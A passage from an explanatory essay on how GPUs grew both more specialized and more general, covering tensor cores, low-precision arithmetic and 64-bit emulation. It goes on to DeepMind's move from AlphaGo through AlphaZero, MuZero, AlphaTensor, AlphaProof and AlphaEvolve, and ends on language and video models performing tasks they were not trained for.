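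In other respects the V100 was more general than any earlier GPU. Nvidia (2017) explains that older GPUs tracked a single position in the program for the whole warp. If two threads in a warp had to update the same record, and a lock admitted only one at a time, an older GPU could run the waiting thread's loop forever without reaching the instructions that release the lock. The V100 tracked each thread's position separately and could alternate between threads. It also had a better cache. In Nvidia's tests, programs that relied on the cache were 7% slower than versions with hand-managed shared memory, compared with 30% on the previous generation.

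With the V100, Nvidia added its most specialized unit in years and also lifted an old restriction on general programs. Its white paper on the chip (2017) fairly describes the design as "highly specialized for running deep learning workloads" and, on the page before, just as fairly as flexible.

### Why fewer digits are faster

The V100's tensor cores took 16-bit inputs, which need smaller multiplier circuits than longer numbers do. Multiplying two n-digit numbers on paper takes n² one-digit products, and a simple multiplier circuit works in much the same way. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 binary digits of precision, so multiplying two of them takes 53×53 = 2,809 one-digit products. A 32-bit number has 24 digits and needs 576, and a 16-bit number has 11 and needs 121. Real multipliers use shortcuts, but they also shrink quickly as the number of digits falls. A 16-bit number also takes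 up half as much memory as a 32-bit one, so the chip can fetch twice as many in the same time.

Multiplication tolerates much more rounding than addition, which caused the trouble that Steinkraus and colleagues had with 24-bit numbers. In 16 bits, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048, because the next number the format can represent is 2,050. Adding up 4,096 ones, one at a time, would therefore give 2,048. To avoid such errors, the tensor core multiplies in 16 bits but can add up the products in 32, and training programs usually keep a 32-bit copy of the weights and apply the small changes to that copy.

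Designers have since reduced number formats to 8 bits and then 4. With so few bits, they have to choose between precision and range. *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024) describes two 8-bit formats for this reason. The forward pass through a network needs more precision, and the backward pass needs more range because its errors vary more in size. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so groups of numbers share a scale factor.

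The table shows peak speeds for one data-centre chip from each generation, in trillions of operations a second. The first four rows come from Dongarra and colleagues, and the last mainly from Nvidia's current specifications:

| Chip (generation) | 64-bit, ordinary cores | 64-bit, tensor cores | 16-bit, ordinary cores | 16-bit, tensor cores | Memory (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (Volta) | 7.8 | none | 31.4 | 125 | 0.9 |
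| A100 (Ampere) | 9.75 | 19.5 | 78 | 312 | 2.0 |
| H200 (Hopper) | 33.5 | 67 | 134 | 989 | 4.8 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 40 | 40 | 80 | 2,250 | 8.0 |
| Rubin (2026) | 33 | 200, emulated | not listed | 4,000 | 19.2 |

From the V100 to Rubin, the 16-bit speed of the tensor cores rose 32-fold and memory bandwidth rose 21-fold, but the 64-bit speed of the ordinary cores rose only about fourfold. Rubin is faster still with shorter numbers, reaching 17,500 trillion operations a second in 8-bit floating point and 35,000 trillion in 4-bit. Nvidia's headline figure of 50,000 trillion assumes that the chip can skip some of the zeros in a matrix.

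Nearly all of this growth came from larger tensor cores and numbers with fewer bits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference improvements* counts 896 tensor cores on Rubin, only 40% more than on the V100. As a result, Rubin now resembles the first TPU. To run at full speed with 4-bit numbers, it has to do about 1,800 operations for every byte it fetches from memory, compared with about 2,700 for the TPU.

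### Scientists and 64-bit arithmetic

Simulations of fluids, molecules and structures mostly need 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Nvidia added 64-bit hardware for scientists in 2008, and later added a 64-bit mode to its tensor cores with the A100. It then reduced 64-bit performance in the Blackwell generation. The B200's 64-bit tensor speed is 40 trillion operations a second, down from 67 trillion for the H200, even though the B200 has two large pieces of silicon and the H200 has one. A later version, the B300, reaches only about 1.3 trillion, based on Nvidia's specification of 10 trillion for a server with eight of them.

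Nvidia had cut 64-bit hardware once before. The Tesla M40, from the Maxwell generation, could do 0.21 trillion 64-bit operations a second, an eighth as many as the older K40. Nvidia restored the hardware in the next generation, which could do 5.3 trillion. Rubin, at 33 trillion, is a similar but partial recovery after the B300, since it is still slower than the B200 at 64-bit operations.

The cuts slow programs that do a lot of 64-bit arithmetic on each number they fetch from memory. Programs that do little are limited by memory speed instead. For y = y + a·x in 64 bits, each element requires two operations and moves 24 bytes. At 8 terabytes a second, memory limits a B200 to 0.67 trillion operations a second, so even the B300's few 64-bit units could keep up. A scientist running a program like this gains more from the faster memory that AI customers paid for than she loses in arithmetic.

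One answer is to do most of the arithmetic in low precision and then correct the result. For example, a computer solving 3x = 1 with only two digits might start with x = 0.33. Since 3×0.33 is 0.99, the remainder is 0.01. Dividing that by 3, again with two digits, gives a correction of 0.0033 and a better answer, 0.3333. Only the remainder needs exact arithmetic, and every round adds two correct digits. Dongarra and colleagues report that a solver using this method on large systems of equations ran 4.4 times faster on an A100 than a pure 64-bit solver and did 5.8 times as much work per watt. On the H200, which has better 64-bit hardware, it was 2.9 times faster.

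Another answer is emulation, which builds long multiplications out of short ones. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678 with hardware that takes only two digits at a time, split the numbers into 12 and 34 and into 56 and 78:

```
12×56           =   672   × 10,000 = 6,720,000
12×78 + 34×56   = 2,840   ×    100 =   284,000
34×78           = 2,652   ×      1 =     2,652
                                     7,006,652
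```

Dongarra and colleagues split each 64-bit number into seven 8-bit integers and let the B200's tensor cores multiply them. This nearly doubled the speed on the standard supercomputer benchmark, which solves a large system of equations, from 34.5 to 68.4 trillion operations a second. The figures are preliminary, and four of the five people who wrote the paper worked for Nvidia, which has an interest in showing that scientists can do without 64-bit hardware. The benchmark also consists mainly of matrix multiplication, and emulating 64-bit arithmetic on tensor cores helps other kinds of programs much less.

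Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* lists 200 trillion operations a second for 64-bit matrix multiplication on Rubin, six times what its 64-bit units can do. The seven-integer method could not reach that speed, because it needs at least 28 short multiplications for each long one. That would require 5,600 trillion short multiplications a second, and Rubin can do only 250 trillion 8-bit integer operations. Nvidia has reduced its support for that format in favour of 8-bit and 4-bit floating point, so the emulation must use other units. Scientists now depend on software that Nvidia has to rework whenever AI moves to a different format.

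In October 2025, Oak Ridge National Laboratory chose AMD's MI430X, which keeps full 64-bit hardware, for its next supercomputer, Discovery.

### Who buys AI chips in 2026

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia's data centre business brought in $107.6 billion, about 93% of the company's revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The other $8.2 billion came from its Edge Computing division, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia no longer reports gaming revenue separately, but it cannot be more than 7% of the total. In December, Ian Buck, who created Brook as a student and is now a vice president at Nvidia, announced that the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks of Rubin chips a month. Park Ji-eun (2026) of the Korean outlet iNews24 calculated that this is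 about 72,000 GPUs.

Players once paid for hardware that only scientists used, but they now use hardware that AI companies pay for. Peddie's *What started as a pixel pusher became the heart of AI* describes how games draw a scene at low resolution and use tensor cores to predict the missing pixels.

Nvidia's largest customers are also trying to depend on it less. For years, outsiders could only rent TPUs in Google's cloud. In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic announced it would use up to a million of them. That December, Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, said Anthropic had ordered about $21 billion worth of TPU systems. OpenAI and Broadcom agreed in October 2025 to build 10 gigawatts of computing capacity with chips designed by OpenAI, starting in late 2026. Amazon and Microsoft design AI chips too. Peddie counted 138 companies making or designing AI processors.

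Nvidia itself has turned to a more specialized design for inference. In December 2025, the start-up Groq announced that it had licensed its inference technology to Nvidia. The licence was not exclusive, and Groq stayed independent, but its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other staff moved to Nvidia. The announcement gave no price, but CNBC reported about $20 billion. Ross had worked on the first TPU and co-wrote Jouppi's paper. Groq's chips keep a network's weights in memory on the chip, so they produce answers very quickly. Nvidia now sells racks of them to work alongside Rubin GPUs, and projects up to 35 times as much output per megawatt for the largest models.

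### The wheel of reincarnation

Theodore Myer and Ivan Sutherland described a similar pattern in their 1968 paper *On the Design of Display Processors*. They had set out to build a simple device that would draw points from a list in a computer's memory. They added commands for lines, then jumps and subroutines so that a picture could reuse its parts, until the device was nearly a complete computer. It then seemed sensible to add a simple special processor to take over the routine drawing, and that processor began to grow more complex too. They called this cycle the "wheel of reincarnation".

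GPUs have gone through the cycle from specialized to general-purpose hardware and back at least once. The GeForce 256 used fixed circuits to take over geometry work from the CPU. Later GPUs made those circuits programmable in 2001 and could run C by 2007. In 2017, Nvidia moved matrix multiplication into a new specialized unit, the tensor core, which has since grown from supporting one kind of input to half a dozen. Nvidia's racks of Groq chips fit the pattern even better because they are separate processors that take over work from the GPU.

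But real GPUs have become more specialized and more general at the same time, whereas the wheel suggests that a chip is at only one point of the cycle at a time. The V100 gained both tensor cores and independent threads. Rasterizers and texture units never became general, and Intel came to regret leaving a fixed rasterizer out of Larrabee. A pattern this loose could fit most products whose designers keep adding things. It also doesn't explain why a turn comes when it does. An economic argument is more useful for that.

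### Who pays for general-purpose chips?

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021), by Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth, argues that for decades CPU sales funded rapid improvements, which led to more sales. Specialized chips were seldom worth designing because CPUs soon caught up. A chip ten times as fast as a CPU loses its lead in little more than three years if CPUs double in speed every year, but keeps it for 24 years if they improve by 10% a year. Once CPU progress slows, users with large, suitable workloads switch to specialized chips. CPUs then lose some of their funding and improve even more slowly, so more users switch. Users whose work suits no specialized chip, or who are too few to pay for one, are left with slowly improving CPUs.

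Google's decision fits this almost exactly. It turned down specialized hardware in 2006, when its needs were small, and changed its mind when the alternative was to double its data centres. Thompson and Spanuth count even the move from CPUs to GPUs as specialization, so a chip is general only in comparison with other chips.

The history of 64-bit arithmetic supports them less clearly. From the V100 to Rubin, ordinary 64-bit cores got about 17% faster each year, while 16-bit matrix multiplication got 47% faster. Scientists have fallen behind, as the argument predicts. However, Nvidia has far more to spend on the GPU than it ever had from games. Scientists share in some of the results, such as a 40% annual rise in memory bandwidth, though they have lost influence over the design. A chip can evidently stop improving for some users when a richer group of customers arrives, as well as when one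 leaves.

GPUs have become more specialized in practice since 2017, and their efficiency has improved much more for AI than for most other work. They can still run any program they could run before.

### Do changing models favour GPUs?

Many people in the industry expect programmable GPUs to stay dominant because models change faster than anyone can design a chip. Nvidia made this case in 2017, writing that programmability lets people develop and deploy new algorithms quickly. A chip usually takes several years to design and several more to earn back its cost, so its designers have to guess what networks will look like long after they start.

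Designers of specialized AI chips have often guessed wrong about which neural networks would be widely used. Jouppi and colleagues counted nine papers on neural network chips at the main computer architecture conference in 2016. All nine dealt with convolutional networks, which made up 5% of the neural network work in Google's data centres. Google presented its TPU paper in June 2017, and none of the six networks in its tests was a transformer, a design that other Google researchers published that same month. Within a few years, transformers had replaced most networks of the kinds that the TPU had mainly run.

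Yet the TPU line survived the change, and Google trains its Gemini models on later versions. Matrix multiplication also takes up most of a transformer's running time, so a chip built for that operation was still useful. Jouppi and colleagues wanted the chip to be flexible enough for networks that did not exist in 2013, and they largely succeeded by building in as few assumptions as possible about any particular network. Only smaller features, such as the 8-bit integers, dated quickly. Later TPUs added floating point, which Google needed for training.

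Nvidia's market share is weak evidence for the value of flexibility, because its customers are also paying for CUDA, a large body of existing software and a reliable supply of chips. A better test would be a new kind of network that ran well on a GPU's ordinary cores and badly on any matrix unit. Researchers have had little reason to look for one, since it would be slow on nearly every AI chip in use, including Nvidia's. On Rubin, a network that could not use the tensor cores would be limited to 130 trillion 32-bit operations a second, less than 1% of the chip's rate for 8-bit matrix multiplication.

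## Game-playing AI from AlphaGo to MuZero

In March 2016, a program called AlphaGo used 48 of Google's TPUs to defeat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, at the board game Go. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built AlphaGo, which could only play Go. Over the next few years, DeepMind removed Go-specific knowledge from its method step by step, until it could also learn chess and video games.

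DeepMind did this on purpose, whereas Lindholm made the vertex unit programmable to improve graphics. When it announced AlphaGo's successor, Google DeepMind (2017) contrasted "specialist systems" full of human expertise with a long-standing ambition to do without human input.

### What AlphaGo took from people

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. A program can't check all the possible continuations, so it has to guess which moves are worth considering and who is ahead. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) introduced AlphaGo, which used separate neural networks for the two jobs. The policy network learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing against itself. The value network learned to predict the winner. AlphaGo used both networks to search ahead, and also played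 quick, rough games to the end to see who won.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. The program also dropped the rough playouts and the hand-designed Go features, so its network took as input only the current and recent positions of the stones. A single network suggested moves and estimated the winner. DeepMind still supplied the rules, and the program still relied on the fact that rotating or mirroring a Go board doesn't change how good the position is for a player.

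### How the program taught itself

AlphaGo Zero chose each move by running 1,600 short simulations. At every position in a simulation, it followed the move with the highest score:

```
score = Q + P × √(all visits) / (1 + visits to this move)
```

Q is the average value the search has found for the move so far, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P is the probability the network gave the move at first sight. (The real program also multiplies the second term by a constant, which is 1 here.)

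Suppose there are two moves, A and B, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The search has tried A 13 times, with an average value of 0.1, and B 3 times, with an average of 0.4. A scores 0.1 + 0.7×4/14 = 0.3, and B scores 0.4 + 0.3×4/4 = 0.7. The next simulation therefore follows B until it reaches a new position, and the network estimates that position's value. If the estimate is 0.8, B's average rises to 0.5.

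If A ends up with 400 of the 1,600 visits and B with 1,200, the search recommends A with 25% and B with 75%. That is usually a better judgment than the network's first guess. The program plays both sides of the game in this way, and at the end the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity for every position in the game:

```
(z − v)² − (sum over moves of π × log p)
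```

Here z is the actual result, v is the network's estimate of it, π is the search's percentages and p is the network's own. If the network estimated 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first part is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second part is 0.99, and it would fall to 0.56 if the network's percentages matched the search's. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network a better target for training.

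AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It was stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol after 36 hours, and after 72 hours it won a match between them by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four:

| Program | Learned from human games | Hardware for playing | Elo rating |
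|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but it also used human games and hand-designed features. It was rated 1,119 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaGo Zero, without that human knowledge, was rated only 327 points higher than Master. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better algorithm and network. The human games were unnecessary, which mattered more for problems with no experts to imitate than for Go.

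### AlphaZero: one method, three networks

DeepMind described AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) and published the full version in *Science* the following year. The researchers removed what was still specific to Go. They stopped using rotations and reflections of the board, since chess pawns only move forward, and allowed for draws. They used nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go.

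In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 against Stockfish, a champion chess program. It beat Elmo, a champion program at shogi (Japanese chess), by 90 to 8 with two draws, and beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 to 40 at Go. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It ran on four TPUs and Stockfish ran on 64 CPU threads, so the chess score may reflect differences in hardware as well as method. Even so, AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and beat a program built on decades of work on the game.

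*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), calls AlphaZero the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. This is true of the method, but Silver and colleagues "trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game", and the chess network could not play Go.

A general method is a training recipe that works in many domains, while a general system is a single trained system that does. AlphaZero was only a general method. The owner of a GeForce 8800 could play a game and then simulate a molecule on the same chip by loading another program, but DeepMind had to start again from random weights to get from chess to shogi. In this respect, AlphaZero was more like a factory that can make many different fixed-function chips. Training was very fast, though, and AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours, with 5,000 TPUs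 playing the training games.

### MuZero learns the rules

AlphaZero still needed the rules of the game to look ahead, because its search used the exact position after each simulated move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed this requirement too with MuZero, which learned three functions. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. The second predicts the next hidden state and any points scored, given a hidden state and a simulated move. The third estimates the value of a hidden state and the best moves from it.

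To look two moves ahead, MuZero applies the first function once, the second twice and the third to the result. It is trained only to predict points, moves and values correctly, so the hidden state doesn't have to be a picture of the board and can leave out anything that doesn't affect the game, such as decoration on a video game's screen. MuZero still depended on the rules, because its real games were played under them and it learned from the results.

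MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games, for which planning programs had not been given usable rules. Its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier program, and it outscored R2D2 in 42 games. Looking ahead helped much less in Atari than in Go, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may have been less accurate in Atari. They left out games with hidden information, such as poker. Although MuZero's method was general, it used a separately trained network for each of the 60 games.

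### Matrix multiplication and mathematics as games

The next step was to describe other problems as games. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues did this for matrix multiplication in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022). Multiplying two 2×2 matrices normally takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven multiplications but more additions. Using his method twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64.

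A smaller example shows how finding such shortcuts can be a game. The sum ac + ad + bc + bd contains four products, which a table can record:

```
      c   d
a     1   1
b     1   1
```

In each move, the player multiplies one combination of a and b by one combination of c and d, then subtracts the result from the table. The aim is to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. Picking a×c, then a×d and so on takes four moves, but picking (a + b)×(c + d) clears the table in one, which shows that one multiplication is enough. For matrices, the table has a third dimension that records which entry of the answer each product belongs to. The table for 4×4 matrices is 16 by 16 by 16.

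Fawzi and colleagues' program, AlphaTensor, kept AlphaZero's loop of search and training but needed a lot of new engineering. There are more than a trillion possible moves at each turn, so the network proposes a sample instead of rating every one. Fawzi's team designed a new network for three-dimensional tables. They also made five million practice puzzles by choosing moves at random and adding them up, which is far easier than finding the moves that solve a given table. The program played on many equivalent versions of the same table, since solving any one of them was enough. AlphaTensor succeeded partly by using these symmetries of its problem, although AlphaZero had become more general by giving up the symmetries of Go.

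AlphaTensor found a way to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one with 76 multiplications instead of 80. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 47, but this method works only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. One trained network handled all matrix sizes up to five, and it did better than networks trained on single sizes. In that respect AlphaTensor was more general than AlphaZero, though only within one family of puzzles.

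*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, which treats a proof as a game in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A position is the list of statements still to prove, and a move is a command that simplifies them or splits them up. A chess player needs only one good continuation, but a program proving "P and Q" has to prove both, so AlphaProof rates such a position by the harder of the two. If P needs three more steps and Q needs five, the value is −5.

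Mathematics also has no starting position from which self-play could reach everything else. Hubert and colleagues therefore used a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, to translate about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Even a bad translation was useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. Its network, a transformer with three billion weights, trained first on code and mathematical text and then on about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs, whereas AlphaGo Zero had learned without human examples.

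At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Experts first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof spent two to three days on each solution, training on variations of the problem. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) reports that a version of Gemini reached the gold-medal standard a year later.

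### AlphaFold stayed in its field

AlphaFold, DeepMind's most influential specialist system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It did not use the AlphaZero loop, which depends on a quick, exact way to score each attempt, because checking a protein's shape requires laboratory work. The second version instead learned from shapes that laboratories had already determined, as Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, stresses how much it relied on decades of such experiments and on earlier statistical methods from biology.

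AlphaFold scored 244.0 on one measure in a 2020 protein structure prediction contest, and the runner-up scored 92.1, according to the review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. Experimentally determined structures then covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) used AlphaFold to extend the coverage to almost all human proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on AlphaFold.

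AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules, but this is still predicting molecular structure. A system can evidently transform a science without becoming more general, since biologists use AlphaFold for many purposes and the trained model does the same kind of task in all of them.

### AlphaEvolve and the turn to language models

In 2025, DeepMind returned to matrix multiplication with *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a system it had not trained for that purpose. AlphaEvolve uses ordinary Gemini models to improve computer programs. It picks a promising program from a database and prompts Gemini to suggest a change, then runs the new version, scores it and stores it for later rounds. The user supplies the first program, which can be crude, and the scoring code.

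AlphaEvolve wrote a search program that found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's algorithm. AlphaEvolve also improved on the best known results for 14 matrix sizes, going beyond AlphaTensor. The same Gemini models worked on more than 50 problems in mathematics, matching the best known answer in about 75% of them and beating it in about 20%. They also improved Google's data centre scheduling.

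AlphaEvolve is general in a way that no earlier system in this history was. Users can give it a new task by writing a scoring program, without retraining a network, much as game developers gave GPUs new effects by writing shaders. But this generality came from Gemini's broad training on text and code rather than from further broadening AlphaZero.

AlphaEvolve can work only on problems whose solutions a computer can score, and good scoring rules are hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians using the system, found that experts spent many months discovering which rules led it to valid solutions. Even so, the system is now in regular use. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system helped design the next generation of TPUs and cut one type of DNA sequencing error by 30%.

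AlphaProof is still used as a component of AlphaProof Nexus, the system described in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026). Gemini drafts a proof with gaps and can call on AlphaProof to fill them. The system solved 9 of the 353 problems it attempted from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Tree search is also still used outside DeepMind. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), the company Harmonic combines it with informal reasoning in its prover, Aristotle.

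It is less clear how much these specialized parts still add. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave general language models a few simple tools and 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. The best model on the full set, Claude Opus 4.8, settled 147, while AlphaProof Nexus had settled 44 at a similar cost per solution. Claude Opus 4.8 was about three months newer than the Gemini model inside Nexus, which may explain some of the gap. Giving the general models helper agents and a memory made no difference to their results.

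## Language and video models beyond their training task

The general language models in Adamczewski's test first learned to predict the next word of a text, a task that isn't specific to mathematics. Their developers later trained them on mathematics and programming as well, but earlier models of the same kind had already performed tasks that nobody had trained them to do.

### Predicting the next word

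A language model takes text and calculates a probability for every word that might come next. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that followed. With logarithms to base 2, if the text is "The capital of France is Paris", the loss on "Paris" is 2 if the model gave it a probability of 0.25, and 1 if it gave 0.5. The correct answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything and developers can train on billions of words.

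Different texts require different knowledge:

| Text so far | Next word | What helps to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | Paris | Geography |
| The French word for cheese is | fromage | French |
| 48 + 76 = | 124 | Addition |
| The glass fell on the stone floor and | shattered | How glass behaves |

The training task names none of these subjects, but a model that can add will have a lower loss on texts that contain sums.

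OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion weights and learned from about eight million web pages. Its developers then tried it on other tasks without changing any weights. To get a summary, they put an article in the prompt, the text that the model continues, and added "TL;DR:", which people online write before a summary. The summaries were hardly better than three sentences picked at random from the article. GPT-2 could also translate French into English, though badly. Its developers had removed most non-English pages, so only about 10 of the training set's 40,000 megabytes were in French.

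Scientists once ran calculations on GPUs by expressing them as scenes to draw. A prompt similarly presents a task to a language model as a text to continue. GPU designers had not planned for scientific calculation, but OpenAI was looking for language models that could perform tasks this way, and it titled its paper *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*.

GPT-3 (2020) was more than a hundred times larger, with 175 billion weights, and it could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt:

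```
dog: chien
bread: pain
cheese:
```

If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with "cheese", the most likely continuation is "fromage", because a list usually keeps the same pattern. With a few solved sums in the prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered all of OpenAI's two-digit addition problems, 80% of the three-digit ones and 9% of the five-digit ones. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found only 17, so the model can't have copied most of its answers. But its accuracy fell steeply as the numbers got longer, which suggests that it hadn't learned a reliable method for addition.

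### A text model with frozen weights

In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021), Lu, Abbeel and colleagues tested whether a model trained on text had learned anything useful for other kinds of data. They took a small version of GPT-2 and froze nearly all of its weights, so that further training could not change them. They trained only the input and output layers, the weights that encode position, and some scaling factors. For one image task, these made up about 107,000 of 124 million weights, or 0.086%. Information could pass from one part of an image to another only through the frozen weights.

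There were seven tasks. In bit memory, the model sees five strings of 1,000 bits and has to restore one of them after half its bits are hidden. XOR asks where two short strings differ, and ListOps asks for the value of nested expressions, such as the maximum of 4, 3 and the minimum of 2 and 3. Three tasks involve recognizing images, one of them with the pixels fed in singly as a long string. The last asks which of 1,195 folds a protein has. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for frozen networks with different earlier training:

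| Earlier training | Bit memory | XOR | ListOps | Digits | Photos | Photos as strings | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 100 | 100 | 38.4 | 98.0 | 68.2 | 38.6 | 12.7 |
| Photographs | 100 | 100 | 37.4 | 97.8 | 72.5 | 43.0 | 7.5 |
| Bit memory | 100 | 100 | 35.4 | 97.8 | 62.6 | 36.7 | 7.8 |
| None (random weights) | 75.8 | 100 | 34.3 | 91.7 | 61.7 | 36.1 | 9.3 |

Lu and colleagues emphasized that the text model did about as well as transformers trained entirely on each task, which scored, for example, 99.1% on digits and 9% on proteins. They concluded that such models learn computations that don't depend on the type of data.

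This is less impressive given that a frozen network with random weights also did fairly well, as the bottom row of the table shows. Much of the result therefore comes from the transformer's structure and the few weights that did change. Training on text added 24 points on bit memory and between 2.5 and 6.5 points on the five tasks other than bit memory and XOR. Unlike training on photographs, it helped with proteins, perhaps because a protein, like a sentence, is a sequence of discrete units with something like a grammar.

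Lu and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison with fully trained transformers was also uneven. Large transformers were hard to train on such small datasets, so some of the results they used for comparison came from networks with only three layers.

In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel and colleagues (2021) found a more serious problem. They attributed the frozen models' strong results to poorly chosen learning rates for the competing models. The learning rate is the size of the step that training takes when it changes the weights, and was a tenth in the earlier single-layer example. With well-chosen rates, a text model matched or beat a network trained from scratch on every task they tried, but only if training could change all of its weights. Training on text had therefore given the model a useful starting point for other data, but had not made it a general computer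 that was ready to use.

### A video generator on vision tasks

Veo 3, Google's video generator, makes an eight-second video from an opening image and a written instruction. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether the model could do the tasks of specialized vision programs without further training. To find the edges in a photograph, they told it to turn the edges into black outlines and fade out everything else, then took the video's last frame as the answer.

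They tried 62 tasks like this, twelve times each, and judged the results themselves. Veo 3 did very well on some and almost always failed on others:

| Task | Successes out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Remove blur from a photograph | 12 |
| Outline the edges | 11 |
| Cover each object in its own colour | 4 |
| Colour a black-and-white photograph | 1 |
| Open a jar with two robot hands | 12 |
| Roll two metal balls around in one hand | 1 |
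| Solve a 4×4 sudoku | 8 |
| Lead a mouse through a maze to some cheese | 2 |
| Pop numbered bubbles in order | 1 |

Wiedemer and colleagues treat any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability. That seems generous, since one success in twelve could be luck. In another task, a person in the video had to get a walnut out of an aquarium. The person used a tool to retrieve it in 11 of the 12 videos, but the tool passed through the glass in 10 of those.

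Google's service uses a language model to rewrite each instruction before Veo sees it, and that model probably solved the sudokus. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore gave mazes, symmetry puzzles and robot navigation tasks to the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro as images. It could not solve them reliably, so Veo probably did at least part of the work on those tasks.

They also measured seven tasks on larger sets of images, often counting the best of ten attempts. Veo 3 solved 78% of 5×5 mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced about half a year earlier. If all the mazes were equally hard, Veo 3 would need a success rate of only 14% per attempt to reach 78%, since 1 − 0.86^10 is 0.78. In a counting task, the model had to line up between one and nine animals, and it got the number right within ten attempts 93% of the time, compared with the 69% expected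 from guessing.

On edge detection, Veo 3's best of ten attempts scored 0.77, compared with 0.90 for the best specialized program. Part of the gap arose because Veo drew real edges, such as those of leaves and tyre treads, that the people who made the reference answers had skipped.

Veo's success rate depended heavily on how the instruction was worded. When it had to complete a random pattern symmetrically, ten wordings of the same instruction gave success rates from 4% to 68%. In visual analogies, Veo 3 could often copy a change of colour or size, but it did worse than chance on reflections and rotations. Taking a majority vote over ten attempts lowered its accuracy on these further, so the errors were systematic.

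The video model failed entirely at some tasks. It could not shade a scene by distance or follow arrows showing which way balls should roll. It tied a knot with impossible rope movements, and it put a golf ball through a vase neck too narrow for it.

Wiedemer and colleagues compare Veo 3 to GPT-3, which also did worse than specialized models on many tasks. They predict that video models will take over machine vision as language models took over language processing. The improvement since Veo 2 supports this prediction, although two models are weak evidence of a trend. Generating video is also an expensive way to find edges in an image, so the prediction depends on costs falling as they did for text.

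### Does training on mathematics help with anything else?

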